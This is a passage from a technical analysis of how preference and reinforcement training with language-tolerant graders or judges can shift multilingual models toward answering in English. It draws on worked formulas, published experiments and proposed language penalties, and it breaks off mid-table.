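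Another remedy is to leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, arguing that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the scores are almost all alike. Without the division, the English replies get +0.15 for the large gap and +0.015 for the small one.

The division also magnifies the push when English is rare. If only one of the eight replies is in English and it scores higher than the rest, which all score the same, its advantage is +2.65. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general pattern for graders that mark replies right or wrong. In large groups, GRPO weights an improvement in a success rate *p* by

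w(p) = 1 / √( p(1 − p) ),

where Dr. GRPO has a constant weight of 1. The same formula holds if we replace "right" with "in English" and suppose that the score depends on nothing else. The weight is then 4.6 when 5% of replies are in English and 2 when half are.

However, a policy that seldom answers in English gives GRPO few chances to compare the languages. If 5% of its replies are in English, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no English reply and so provide no direct evidence about which language scores higher. Only about 6% of groups contain two or more English replies, as in the worked example.

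### Picking the best of eight

Some methods draw several replies, keep the one with the highest score and train on it. If each reply has a 5% chance of being in English, the chance that at least one of eight is in English is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34.

If an English reply wins whenever one is drawn, 34% of the selected replies are in English, nearly seven times the original share. This share rises with the number of replies drawn, from 23% for five to 96% for 64, the number that DeepSeekMath drew for each question.

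English always winning is the extreme case. If the judge is tolerant and replies in the two languages are equally good, 5% of the selected replies are still in English. In an intermediate case, if scores in each language follow a normal distribution with the same spread and English scores average one standard deviation higher, about 14% of the selected replies are in English.

### From selected replies to DPO pairs

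A developer can make a DPO pair by using the highest-scoring reply as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring reply as the rejected one. As with reward models, only pairs whose two replies are in different languages provide direct evidence about which language to reply in. When the chosen reply is in English and the rejected one is in Turkish, DPO makes the model more likely to answer in English.

A tolerant judge pushes the model toward English when mixed pairs have English as the chosen reply more often than Turkish. If the replies are equally good, English is chosen over Turkish in 4.75% of pairs and Turkish over English in another 4.75%, so the two kinds balance. If English is one standard deviation ahead, the English reply is the best of eight for about 14% of prompts but the worst for only about 1%. Nearly all the mixed pairs then train the model to prefer English, even though nobody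 intended them to affect its choice of language.

From the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO, we can work out how far such pairs would move the policy. If English wins a share *w* of mixed comparisons, and the simplifying assumption of one score per language holds, then at the optimum

new odds of English = old odds of English × ( w / (1 − w) )^(1/β).

With *w* = 0.55 and β = 0.1, the share of English rises from 5% to 28%, the same as for a reward gap of 0.2. If English won every time, the formula would have no finite answer, and the share would keep rising until training stopped.

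Preference data can be very lopsided on a property that isn't one of the judge's criteria. Dang and colleagues paired replies that one model had written directly in the user's language with replies that they had machine-translated from English. Their reward model ranked the translated reply lower in 91% of pairs. They wanted this result because it steers the policy away from the awkward style of translations. Both replies in each pair were in the same language. But if English replies won 91% of comparisons with replies in the user's language, the share of English would rise from 5% to 84% at the optimum, even with their cautious β of 0.5.

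Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured a parallel case with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They trained a reward model on data that excluded every reply with lists or bold text. When two replies differed only in formatting, the reward model picked the one with a list 51.0% of the time, which is close to chance, and the one with bold text 57.5% of the time. But when they used it to choose the best and worst of five replies for DPO, the trained model used more lists and bold text than before. This may be because the replies with lists were better or longer in other ways, as English replies might be. The reward model may also treat lists differently in ordinary replies than it did in the test.

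Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that policies exploit format biases because formatting is easier to change than quality. Language is probably also easier to change than quality for a model that already writes good English. Such a model can switch to English with a single token, which is easier than learning to explain inflation better in Turkish.

### Repeated rounds

A developer can repeat the process by drawing new replies from the trained policy, scoring them and training again. If the reference policy stays the same, the optimal share of English is fixed, at 28% in the main example, no matter how long training lasts. But DeepSeekMath describes an iterative version of GRPO in which the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round. Under the same odds formula, each round multiplies the odds of English by 7.39, so the share rises from 5% to 28%, then 74%, then more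 than 95%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by three.

English spreads even faster in the extreme case, where an English reply always wins if a group of eight contains one. If the policy learns to match the selected replies, its share of English goes from 5% to 34% in one round and to 96% in the next. By then, most groups contain only English replies, so even a judge that penalized English could do little, because it would deduct the same amount from every reply in the group.

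Repeated rounds of DPO don't push a model toward English if the two replies in each pair are always in the same language. She et al. ran three rounds, drawing new replies from the updated model each time, and both replies in every pair were in the same non-English language. They preferred the reply closer in meaning to the model's English solution.

### Graders that check only the answer

Some graders are tolerant by design because they check only a small part of the reply. The reward in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* is 1 if a reply contains the correct final answer to a math problem and 0 otherwise. A reply to a Hindi question about the price of 12 notebooks gets full marks for the right number, whether its explanation is in Hindi or English. A grader that checks only the letter of a multiple-choice answer also accepts an explanation in either language. A grader that checks whether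 a reply is valid JSON, a format for structured data, is similarly tolerant if it accepts English text in the fields.

Raj and colleagues trained one version of their model with graders of these kinds and no language term. They warn that such graders create "room for language drift", and English became much more common in the model's answers on one test. An exact-answer grader can reward English indirectly. If the model calculates more reliably while writing in English, its English answers are correct more often, so training reinforces the English explanation along with the right number.

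Removing the KL penalty removes the other constraint that would keep the language stable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 on the grounds that a rule-based grader stays accurate however far the policy moves, whereas a reward model might not. That is a good argument about correctness, but the KL penalty also discourages changes in properties the grader does not check, including the language of the explanation. With β at 0, a policy gets the same reward whether it gives every correct answer in English or in Hindi. Even if the model is equally accurate in both languages, its share of English could then drift up or down by chance, because the replies that score well in a small sample may happen to be mostly in one language, and the reward does not correct the drift.

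The formulas also treat each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on mostly English prompts, where English is the right language, could therefore make English more likely after a Hindi prompt too. Raj and colleagues saw this happen in the opposite direction. After training with only Indian-language data and rewards, their model answered English prompts in Indian scripts.

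## Has preference training moved real models toward English?

Some models have answered more often in English after preference training, or after similar training with simpler graders. In the clearest case, from the company Gnani.AI, the share of English answers to a set of questions in Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Other models have kept answering in the expected language. No published experiment seems to show that a judge's tolerance of wrong-language replies caused such a shift.

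### Command R Base, one stage at a time

Marchisio and colleagues measured language confusion after each stage of tuning Command R Base, which Cohere turned into Command R. The first stage was supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and the second was preference tuning. One run used only English data, and the other added multilingual data, most of it machine-translated, which made up 10% of the supervised examples and 50% of the preference data. The table gives percentages.

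| Stage | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| English supervised tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| English preference tuning after that | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual supervised tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual preference tuning after that | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |

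In the English-only run, supervised tuning lowered the monolingual line-level pass rate (LPR) by 8.4 points, and preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5. Each rate is an average over about 2,600 prompts, so the 3.5-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the replies, though a second training run might have given a different figure.

The averages combine languages with very different results. About two-thirds of the drop during English preference tuning came from Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian. The next table shows results for five languages across the English-only run. Its last column gives the pass rate after preference tuning when an English prompt specified which language to use.

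| Language | Base model | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | After preference tuning, language named in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 92.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 | 90.1 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 59.6 | 46.0 | 87.7 |
| Arabic | 94.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 86.4 |
| Korean | 94.2 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 84.3 |
| Italian | 74.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 83.9 |

After preference tuning, the model answered only about half of the Turkish questions entirely in Turkish, but it replied in Turkish to 90% of the English prompts that asked for it. So it could still write Turkish, but had become worse at answering in Turkish without an explicit request. In all 14 languages, preference tuning raised the rate at which the model followed English requests to reply in that language, presumably because English preference data rewards following English instructions in general.

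A tolerant judge can't explain this drop, because English-only preference data has no Turkish prompts, so no evaluator in that run scored an English reply to a Turkish question. More likely, training on English prompts changed how the model responds to prompts in other languages. The multilingual run supports this explanation, since its monolingual LPR stayed near 99% through preference tuning and rose from 96.8% to 100% in Turkish.

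Preference tuning also left more English words in replies that were otherwise in the right language. In the English-only run, the word-level pass rate (WPR) fell in all six languages where the team checked for English words. It fell most in Russian, from 100% to 89.6%, while Russian LPR barely changed (68.0% to 67.7%). In the multilingual run, WPR fell from 95.5% to 93.4%, almost entirely because of Russian and Korean.

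In an appendix, Marchisio and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they offer only as a hypothesis that deserves more work. Other researchers have found that DPO can make both replies in a training pair less probable, including the better one. If that happened here, words that were rare or absent in the training pairs would become relatively more probable. That would explain an increase in odd words, but it fits this measurement poorly. The check for these six languages looks for ordinary English words, and under this hypothesis English-only training should have made those less probable.

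### Gnani.AI's released model

Raj and colleagues started from a model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. It handles Indian languages including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, and it already answered in the requested script 93.5% to 99.1% of the time. They trained it for 40 steps with GRPO on math problems, multiple-choice questions, structured outputs such as JSON, and workplace tasks that require calling software tools. None of the graders' scores depended on the language of the reply. Gnani.AI released the resulting model.

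The shift toward English appeared on XQuAD-Indic, a reading test in which the model gets a passage and a question in an Indian language and should answer with a phrase from the passage. The starting model gave 8.7% of its answers in English, and the released model gave 91.7%. The F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference phrase, fell from 36.5 to 17.2. On the English version of the test, F1 rose from 67.2 to 78.9, so the model had not become worse at finding phrases in general.

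Answering in English would lower F1 even if every answer were correct, because an English phrase usually shares no words with a Hindi one. But the 8.3% of answers that were not in English could contribute at most 8.3 points of F1, so at least half of the 17.2 points that remained after the drop must come from answers counted as English. These are probably numbers, dates or names that also appear in the passage. Wordy answers don't explain the drop, because grading that tolerated extra prose changed F1 by at most 0.24 points.

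The released model didn't switch to English on every task. Its score for translating English into Indian languages rose from 14.6 to 36.3 on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. That could hardly have happened if it had been writing English. A translation prompt has to name the target language, while a question in Hindi only implies that the answer should be in Hindi. After English-only preference tuning, Command R Base likewise followed explicit requests for a language more often and implicit ones less often. At least one result doesn't fit this pattern. The released model's F1 rose from 16.2 to 44.1 on XorQA-Indic, another question-answering test that requires answers in an Indian script.

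### Did English answers earn higher rewards?

Raj and colleagues looked for a reward gap between scripts in the replies they had saved from training. In every GRPO group that contained both Latin-script and Indian-script answers, they subtracted the mean reward of the Indian-script answers from that of the Latin-script answers. The average difference over 1,148 groups was 0.168 in favor of Latin script, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.187. The table shows the difference by task.

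| Task | Share of the mixed-script groups | Extra reward for Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs | 43.4% | 0.259 |
| Workplace tasks | 19.3% | 0.248 |
| Multiple choice | not reported | 0.103 |
| Math | not reported | 0.001 |

Structured outputs and workplace tasks account for 95.4% of the average difference. In both, a successful reply can consist largely of English function names and other machine-readable text. Suppose a Hindi prompt asks the model to book a meeting. A correct call to the calendar tool may be almost entirely in Latin script, while a reply that explains in Hindi why the model can't book the meeting gets no credit. The Latin-script reply scores higher because it completed the task, not because the grader favored English.

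Text in Latin script also isn't always English, since people often write Hindi in Latin letters, and the model's supervised training data included such text. The 0.168 is therefore an association between script and reward. The replies in a group could also differ in correctness, length and formatting, and the team did not score translations of the same reply to separate these effects.

In math, Latin-script answers earned almost no extra reward, which is at odds with the idea that the model gets more answers right when it writes them in English. One reason may be that this model reasons before it answers, and the comparison uses only the script of the final answer. The model has already done the calculation before it starts writing that answer in Hindi or English.

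The main estimate of the gap leaves out answers shorter than 20 characters, because a bare number or option letter is little evidence of language choice. Including them shrinks the gap to 0.066, and in math the difference becomes −0.082, in favor of Indian scripts. A second training run with a different random seed gave 0.115. All the overall estimates are positive, but they come from an incomplete sample. The team had saved 80,000 of about 125,800 replies, mostly from early in training. The training software had also discarded groups whose replies all earned the same reward, and the team could not tell which groups these were.

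Mixed-script groups became rare during training. In fresh samples from the model, they made up 1.7% of groups at step 20, 0.9% at step 30 and none at step 40. If the remaining replies were mostly in English, as the XQuAD-Indic results suggest, a penalty on English would by then have had little effect.

The timing and direction of the gap are consistent with a tolerant grader pushing the model toward English, but they don't show that the gap caused the shift. The English answers appeared on a reading test, while most of the gap came from JSON and tool calls, so the habit of answering in English would have had to carry over from those tasks to reading. Raj and colleagues also trained only one model family, and the main comparison uses a single seed.

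### Rewarding only correct answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* They measured the language of the worked solution that a model writes before its final answer to a math problem, not the language of the answer itself. The user can read this solution, so the result is still relevant to a student who wants an explanation in Spanish.

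The released version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, usually wrote these solutions in English. When asked for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic or Russian, it used the requested language in 39.8% of its solutions, and almost never when that language was Spanish, French or Arabic. The team first gave it supervised training on 43,218 worked solutions in English and those five languages, which raised the share to 99.4%. They then trained this model with PPO on 16,754 math problems divided among the six languages. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, with a penalty for very long responses.

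After 700 steps, only 8.7% of the solutions were in the requested language. The table shows averages over the five non-English languages, as percentages of all responses.

| Measure | Released model | After supervised training | After PPO for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution in the requested language | 39.8 | 99.4 | 8.7 |
| Correct final answer | 76.2 | 61.4 | 60.5 |
| Solution did not finish normally | 4.7 | 21.1 | 0.3 |
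| Correct, finished and in the requested language | 28.6 | 60.2 | 5.0 |

The failure rates in the third row could explain why English may have earned more reward. After supervised training, 21.1% of responses to non-English problems got stuck in a loop or ran out of space, compared with 3.2% of responses to English problems. If English solutions to Spanish problems failed as rarely as responses to English problems, they would have reached a final answer more often than Spanish solutions and so earned more reward on average. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues report failure rates by the language of the problem, not for English and Spanish solutions to the same problem.

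Switching to English did not produce more correct answers by the end of training. Li and colleagues trained another version of the same supervised model with a language term in the reward. It wrote 99.8% of its solutions in the requested language and failed to finish only 0.5% of them. It got 60.1% of the answers right, against 60.5% for the version without the term. The model could therefore learn to finish its solutions in Spanish or Arabic too.

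The shift was also partly a return to earlier behavior, since the released model had written mostly in English before the supervised training. A model that had always written its solutions in Spanish might shift less toward English under the same reward. These results come from one small model on competition math, where the final answer is usually a number that a grader can check whatever language the solution is in.

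### Training against a learned judge

In a second round, Raj and colleagues replaced their narrow graders with an LLM judge that reads the whole answer. They trained the judge on 262,834 examples. Of these, 72.4% came from the company's own preference data in Indian languages and the rest from HelpSteer3, whose multilingual annotators had penalized replies in the wrong language.

The judge compared two replies at a time and scored each. To avoid comparing every pair, the team arranged the replies to a prompt in a ring and had the judge compare each with its two neighbors. Each reply appeared once in first position and once in second, and its reward was the mean of its two scores. Training also included a KL penalty against the starting model.

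The team ran two versions of this training. The plain version adjusted the reward for length but had no language term. The extended version also penalized repetition and, for some prompts, very long reasoning. It added 0.25 to the reward if the answer's script matched the prompt's and subtracted 0.15 if it clearly didn't. The table gives results on XQuAD-Indic for the runs that started from the released model. An answer counts as being in an Indian script if at least half its characters are.

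| Model | Median length (characters) | Answers in an Indian script (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 14 | not measured | 17.2 |
| Plain version, step 50 | 153 | 43.7 | 15.1 |
| Extended version, step 40 | 210 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Extended version, step 50 | 83 | 53.1 | 22.8 |

The plain version probably moved the model away from English. The released model gave 91.7% of its answers in English, so at most about 8% were in an Indian script. After training with the judge, 43.7% were in an Indian script, even though the reward had no language term and the KL penalty pulled the policy toward a model that answered mostly in English. The judge may have learned from its training data to prefer answers in the user's language, but this is a guess, because Raj and colleagues report no test of how it scores wrong-language replies. The 43.7% figure is also a single measurement from a single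 run.

Raj and colleagues note that the extended version produced a higher share of Indian-script answers than the plain one. This is true at step 50, where the difference was 9 points, but the extended version's share had risen 42 points in the previous ten steps, from only 11.2%. When the share can change that much in ten steps, a 9-point difference between two runs is weak evidence. Even if the difference is real, the repetition and reasoning penalties may have contributed to it.

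The low F1 scores in this round are poor evidence about language, because length alone can lower F1. Suppose the reference is a three-word phrase, and the model answers with a 24-word sentence in perfect Hindi that contains all three words. Precision is 3/24 = 0.125 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.125 × 1 / 1.125 = 0.22, even though the answer is correct and in the right language.

The team also started both versions from an unreleased sibling model, which they had trained with a language term. After only 20 steps, its F1 fell from 50.4 to 19.3 in the plain version and 17.7 in the extended one, while its score on an instruction-following test in Indian languages rose from 60.0 to 62.1 and 64.0. A general shift to English should have lowered that score too, so Raj and colleagues conclude that the drop in F1 was not a language effect. They suspect that the judge scored fuller answers higher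 than short phrases copied from the passage, but they did not measure this.

Raj and colleagues recovered about 90% of the lost F1 without an evaluator. Starting from the extended version at step 20, they used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's next-token probabilities. The teacher was the sibling model from before the judge round. After 20 steps, F1 had risen from 17.7 to 47.1. The median answer was 26 characters long, compared with the teacher's 18, and 83.2% of answers were in an Indian script. They don't report what share was in an Indian script before distillation, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery came from language and how much from shorter answers.

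### Models that showed no sign of drift

Preference training doesn't always move a model toward English, but the evidence is mostly indirect because many studies report only which model's answers a judge preferred. Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model for 23 languages, on 50,000 preference pairs and compared its answers with the original model's. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and the first rule in its prompt was that a good answer should be in the language of the instruction.

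Even the models trained only on English pairs did slightly better than the original model in the other 22 languages. The DPO model won 42.9% of comparisons and lost 40.9%, and the RLOO model won 46.3% and lost 39.3%. When the training pairs covered all 23 languages, the RLOO model won 54.0% and lost 38.0%. These RLOO runs used a β of only 0.01, which could in theory let a tiny reward gap change the model's choice of language.

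A model that had mostly switched to English should have lost many more of these comparisons, so a large shift is unlikely. A small shift could easily go unnoticed. If 5% of the trained model's replies had switched to English and the judge had counted every one as a loss, the model's loss rate would have risen by at most five percentage points, and better answers elsewhere could have offset that. GPT-4 Turbo may also have overlooked some wrong-language replies despite the rule.

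The starting models may explain part of the difference between Aya 23 and Command R Base, since both had English-only preference tuning. Aya 23 had already received supervised training in all 23 languages, while Command R Base had received it only in English. Supervised training in a language might protect a model from later English-only preference training, though neither study tested this. Any such protection has limits, because Qwen3-4B returned to English after multilingual supervised training.

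In *CroCo*, Zhang and colleagues also report wins for EuroLLM-9B after DPO, using a reward model trained only on English preferences. With a Qwen model as the judge, the tuned model beat the original in all seven languages of the main comparison, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. A second judge, from Mistral, gave rates from 51.1% to 56.9%. The team checked the multilingual training pairs and found that a systematic preference for English in them was unlikely, but win rates can't show whether the share of English replies rose by a few points.

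Some teams have trained models specifically to avoid language confusion and then measured reply language directly. Choo and colleagues found that DPO raised the share of replies that passed their word check, which started at 96.68%. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a larger improvement with ORPO, which combines supervised training on the better reply with a penalty on the worse one. At a high temperature of 1.2, the untuned OLMo2 model had an average LPR of 30.4%, while the ORPO-tuned models had near-perfect pass rates. DPO did substantially worse than ORPO under the same conditions.

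So preference training can also make a model more likely to stay in the expected language. The weaker results for DPO are compatible with the concern in Marchisio and colleagues' appendix that DPO can make both replies in a pair less probable. ORPO has a supervised part that directly raises the probability of the better reply.

### Has anyone varied only the judge's tolerance?

No published study seems to have trained the same model twice with the same judge, changing only how the judge treats wrong-language replies. Three experiments come fairly close. The table gives the percentage of text in the expected language at the end of each run. The measure is complete solutions in the first experiment, answers in an Indian script in the second, and monolingual LPR in the third.

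| Runs compared | Expected language (%) | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers, without and with a language term (Li and colleagues) | 8.7 and 99.8 | Batch size, length limit, number of steps |
| Learned judge, without and with extra terms (Raj and colleagues) | 43.7 and 53.1 | Penalties for repetition and long reasoning |
| English-only and multilingual tuning (Marchisio and colleagues) | 74.3 and 98.9 | Supervised examples, prompts and preference pairs |

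The experiment by Li and colleagues is the strongest of the three. Both runs began from the same model and used the same problems. A difference in batch size or length limit is unlikely to explain a 91-point gap. The result is good evidence that a grader that ignores language can allow a large shift to English, and that a language term can prevent it.

That experiment is weaker evidence about judges, because its grader only checked the final answer against a key, while an LLM judge reads the whole reply and may deduct something for the wrong language without being told to. The judge that Raj and colleagues trained may have done so, since the model gave more answers in Indian scripts after training against it. The answer-key experiment also compared a grader that ignored language with one that rewarded the right language, so it doesn't show how large a judge's penalty has to be before a model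 stops drifting.

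## How can the language of a reply be made to count?

The easiest way to make a judge penalize replies in the wrong language is to tell it to. Raju and colleagues did this after GPT-4o rated an English answer above a Hungarian one. They took the default judge prompt from MT-Bench, an earlier chat benchmark, and added an instruction to penalize wrong-language replies. They don't report how many verdicts the instruction changed, so it is unclear how well it works. A team could easily test this by grading the same pairs with and without the instruction and counting the verdicts that change among pairs with only one reply in the expected language.

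Such a rule needs an exception for users who ask for a different language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) included one in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*. They used a version of Llama 3, trained with DPO on English preferences, to score replies in Spanish, Russian, German and French. The model scored each reply against the English version of the question, which alone would suggest that the reply should be in English. They therefore put a sentence before the question, asking for an answer in only the named language "unless explicitly instructed to respond in a different language". A reward model has no grading instructions to edit, but a developer can state the expected language this way in the prompt it scores.

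It is less certain that the added sentence lowers the score of an English reply. In this method the score is

score = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − α × length,

where π is the model after DPO, π_ref is the model before it, and *x* is the English question with the added sentence. An English reply to a request for Spanish is improbable under both models. If DPO left it exactly as improbable as before, the two probabilities cancel and the reply loses nothing. Command R Base did get better at following such requests during English preference tuning, when its cross-lingual pass rate rose from 78.3% to 85.7%. If DPO changed Llama by a similar amount, an English reply would lose about half of β, or 0.05 when β is 0.1.

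Yang and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4o's choices on 100 pairs per language. Agreement averaged 66% when the question was in English with the added sentence, and 59% when it was in the user's language. Both the question's language and the added sentence differ between the two set-ups, so the seven-point difference doesn't isolate the sentence's effect. The translation requests in *M-RewardBench* state the expected language, but they can't measure this effect either, because both candidate translations are in that language.

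### Checking the language with a program

A program can check the language of a reply without relying on the judge. It runs a language identifier on the reply and compares the result with the expected language, which it takes from a label attached to the prompt.

Developers can use the result of the language check as a gate or as a language term. A gate gives the lowest possible score to any reply that fails the check, while a language term only adds to the score or subtracts from it. Suppose a judge scores two answers to a Turkish question and gives the English one 8 out of 10 and the Turkish one 6. A gate cuts the English answer to 0, while a one-point penalty leaves it at 7, still above the Turkish answer. However, a gate also gives 0 to a good Turkish answer that the program mistakes for another language.

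A chat benchmark could count every wrong-language reply as a loss before it reaches the judge. Li and colleagues did something similar in their math tests, where one measure counted a solution only if it was correct, finished and in the requested language.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a language term subtracts λ from every English reply to a Turkish question. The reward gap falls from Δ to Δ − λ, and the odds formula for training with a KL penalty becomes

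new odds of English = old odds of English × exp( (Δ − λ) / β ).

The table shows the share of English replies at the optimum for a model that starts at 5%, with Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| Penalty λ | English replies (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 |

A penalty equal to the gap only keeps the share of English replies at its starting level. A smaller penalty slows the drift toward English but doesn't stop it, so a developer has to estimate the gap before choosing λ. The gap can also vary by task. A penalty of 0.1 would have been too small for Gnani.AI's structured outputs, where replies in Latin script scored about 0.26 higher, but ample for its math problems, where they scored almost no higher.

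The formula assumes a perfect detector. Suppose the program mistakes 5% of the English replies for Turkish and doesn't penalize them. The multiplier is then

exp(Δ/β) × ( 0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−λ/β) ).

With λ = 0.3, this is 0.72 instead of 0.37, and the share of English falls only to 3.6%. The detector misses about half of the remaining English replies, compared with 5% before training, so training favors the kind of English that the detector overlooks. Raising λ can't bring the share of English below 1.9%, because the penalty never applies to replies that the detector misses.

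False alarms change how the model writes Turkish. Suppose 10% of its Turkish replies contain so many English technical terms that the program rejects them. With the same λ and β, each of these replies becomes about 20 times (exp(3)) less probable relative to other Turkish replies. Their share of Turkish replies drops from 10% to about 0.5%, even if Turkish engineers prefer them.

### Gnani.AI's second model

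Gnani.AI used a language term when it trained a sibling of its released model, the one that came to answer a reading test mostly in English. Raj and colleagues started both from the same supervised model. For the sibling, they added instruction-following prompts in Indian languages, which made up 20.8% of the training prompts, and scored the replies to them with

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep.

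R_task is the share of the prompt's instructions that the reply satisfies, R_lang is the share of words in the final answer that are in the expected script, and R_rep measures repetition. Malformed or abandoned answers get −0.25 instead. Because R_lang covers only the final answer, the model can reason in any language. Some languages, such as Hindi and Marathi, share a script, so the team also used language identification to tell them apart, and skipped R_lang when the language was unknown.

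A weight of 0.3 is not always enough to offset one missed instruction. Suppose a Hindi prompt contains four instructions. A Hindi reply that follows three scores 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 and beats an English reply that follows all four and scores 1.00. If the prompt contains only three instructions, a Hindi reply that misses one scores 0.67 + 0.3 = 0.97 and loses to an English reply that follows all three.

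The sibling recovered the scores that had fallen in the released model, but did worse on several other tests. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Released model | Sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Indian languages (XQuAD-Indic, exact match) | 12.9 | 32.0 |
| Reading, Indian languages (IndicQA, exact match) | 12.2 | 23.5 |
| Instruction following, Indian languages (IndicIFEval-ground) | 33.1 | 60.0 |
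| Instruction following, Hindi (IFEval-Hindi) | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| Math (MATH) | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 61.3 | 48.2 |

We can't attribute the gains or losses to the language term, because the sibling also had new training tasks, a repetition penalty, extra English prompts, smaller groups of replies and a minimum divisor in the GRPO calculation. Raj and colleagues say that the most useful next experiment would separate the effect of the new task data from that of the language and repetition terms.

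The term also didn't keep the model's answers in the right script. On a translated instruction-following test, the share of output in the expected script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%, though the model followed more of the instructions. One reason may be that about four-fifths of the training prompts had no language term, including those for structured outputs and workplace tasks, where answers in Latin script had tended to score higher. The 0.3 may also have been too little to outweigh the gain when an English answer followed one more instruction.

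Rewarding Indian scripts can also make a model overuse them. Training on Indian-language prompts alone led the model to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. Under such training, a model that always writes in an Indian script gets the same reward as one that follows the user's language. To prevent this, the team included 1,509 English prompts, 9.9% of the total. The sibling's exact-match score on the English reading test was 61.9%, close to the released model's 63.7%, so it evidently still answered most English questions in English.

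Training a model to follow explicit requests for a language was much easier than training it to follow implicit ones. In a separate test, when the prompt named Hindi, the share of output in the right script rose from 38.4% to 90.5% in 20 training steps. When the prompt only implied the language or referred to it indirectly, the share stayed near zero. This is a serious limitation because most users never name the language they expect.

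### A language term alongside a judge

Some training with LLM judges already rewards the expected language. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained in Translation*, describe a method called SP3F, short for Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on math problems in 18 languages. It first imitated solutions translated from English and then went through a variant of GRPO with the reward

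r = r_accuracy + r_format + r_language + r_judge.

The first three terms are each 0 or 1. The language term is 1 if the language identifier Lingua classifies at least 70% of the response as being in the expected language. The threshold allows for mathematical symbols. For the last term, GPT-4o-mini compares the model's eight responses to a problem in pairs, and each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

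The judge is given an English reference solution and picks the response closer to it in meaning, a criterion that doesn't obviously favor Swahili over English. The language term compensates by starting a correct, well-formatted English response one point behind a Swahili one that is also correct and well formatted. Even if the English response wins all its comparisons and the Swahili one loses all of its own, the two only tie. But if the English response is correct and the Swahili one is wrong, their first three terms add up to the same score, and the judge's comparisons determine which ranks higher.

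The table gives averages over four tests, in percent. A response counts as "in the expected language" if at least 70% of it is in that language.

| Stage | Correct | In the expected language |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.8 | 78.8 |
| After supervised training | 21.7 | 82.1 |
| After reward training without the judge | 57.8 | 96.1 |
| After reward training with the judge | 61.9 | 95.4 |

Adding the judge raised accuracy by about four points and slightly lowered the share in the expected language. The drop comes mainly from one test, a set of harder math problems, where that share fell from 86.1% to 82.9% while accuracy rose from 44.5% to 56.8%. On the other three tests, the share was above 98% with and without the judge. The judge may have pulled the model slightly toward English, or the better solutions may have contained more notation that Lingua could not classify.

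The model also reliably replied in the language of the problem when that language was outside its training set. On the same harder math test, 92.0% of its responses to Turkish problems were in Turkish, compared with 70.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat version of the base model. The difference may not be due to the language term, because all of the training after the base model differed between the two.

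Sutawika and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing term because the model could learn to write short responses that scored 100% when the reward depended on the exact share of text in the expected language.

An all-or-nothing term can have the same side effect if it is too strict. Choo and colleagues tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for replies without language confusion and −1 for all others. They did not reward quality. Replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct became much shorter almost at once. Gemma-3-4B-IT's fell to about three-quarters of their original length, and only Qwen3-8B's stayed stable. A single word in the wrong language brought the reward to −1, so shorter replies were safer. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong language, a 300-word reply passes 74% of the time and a 30-word reply 97%. With SP3F's 70% threshold, a stray word doesn't lower the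 reward, and SP3F's other terms reward a correct, well-argued answer.

### Wrong-language replies as rejected examples

Developers can also teach the penalty with training pairs in which the chosen reply is in the expected language and the rejected one is not. These pairs supply the evidence that same-language pairs lack. Choo and colleagues had each of their four small models write 16 replies to every prompt in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. They paired a reply that passed their word check with one that failed, and trained on the pairs with DPO and with ORPO. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate replies from Bactrian-X, a multilingual dataset. Their own method, Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO), corrects single tokens instead of whole replies.

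They ran the comparison twice, once exempting English and once counting it as an error. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed and the average accuracy on general tests, across the four models and four languages.

| Training | Pass, English exempt | Accuracy | Pass, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
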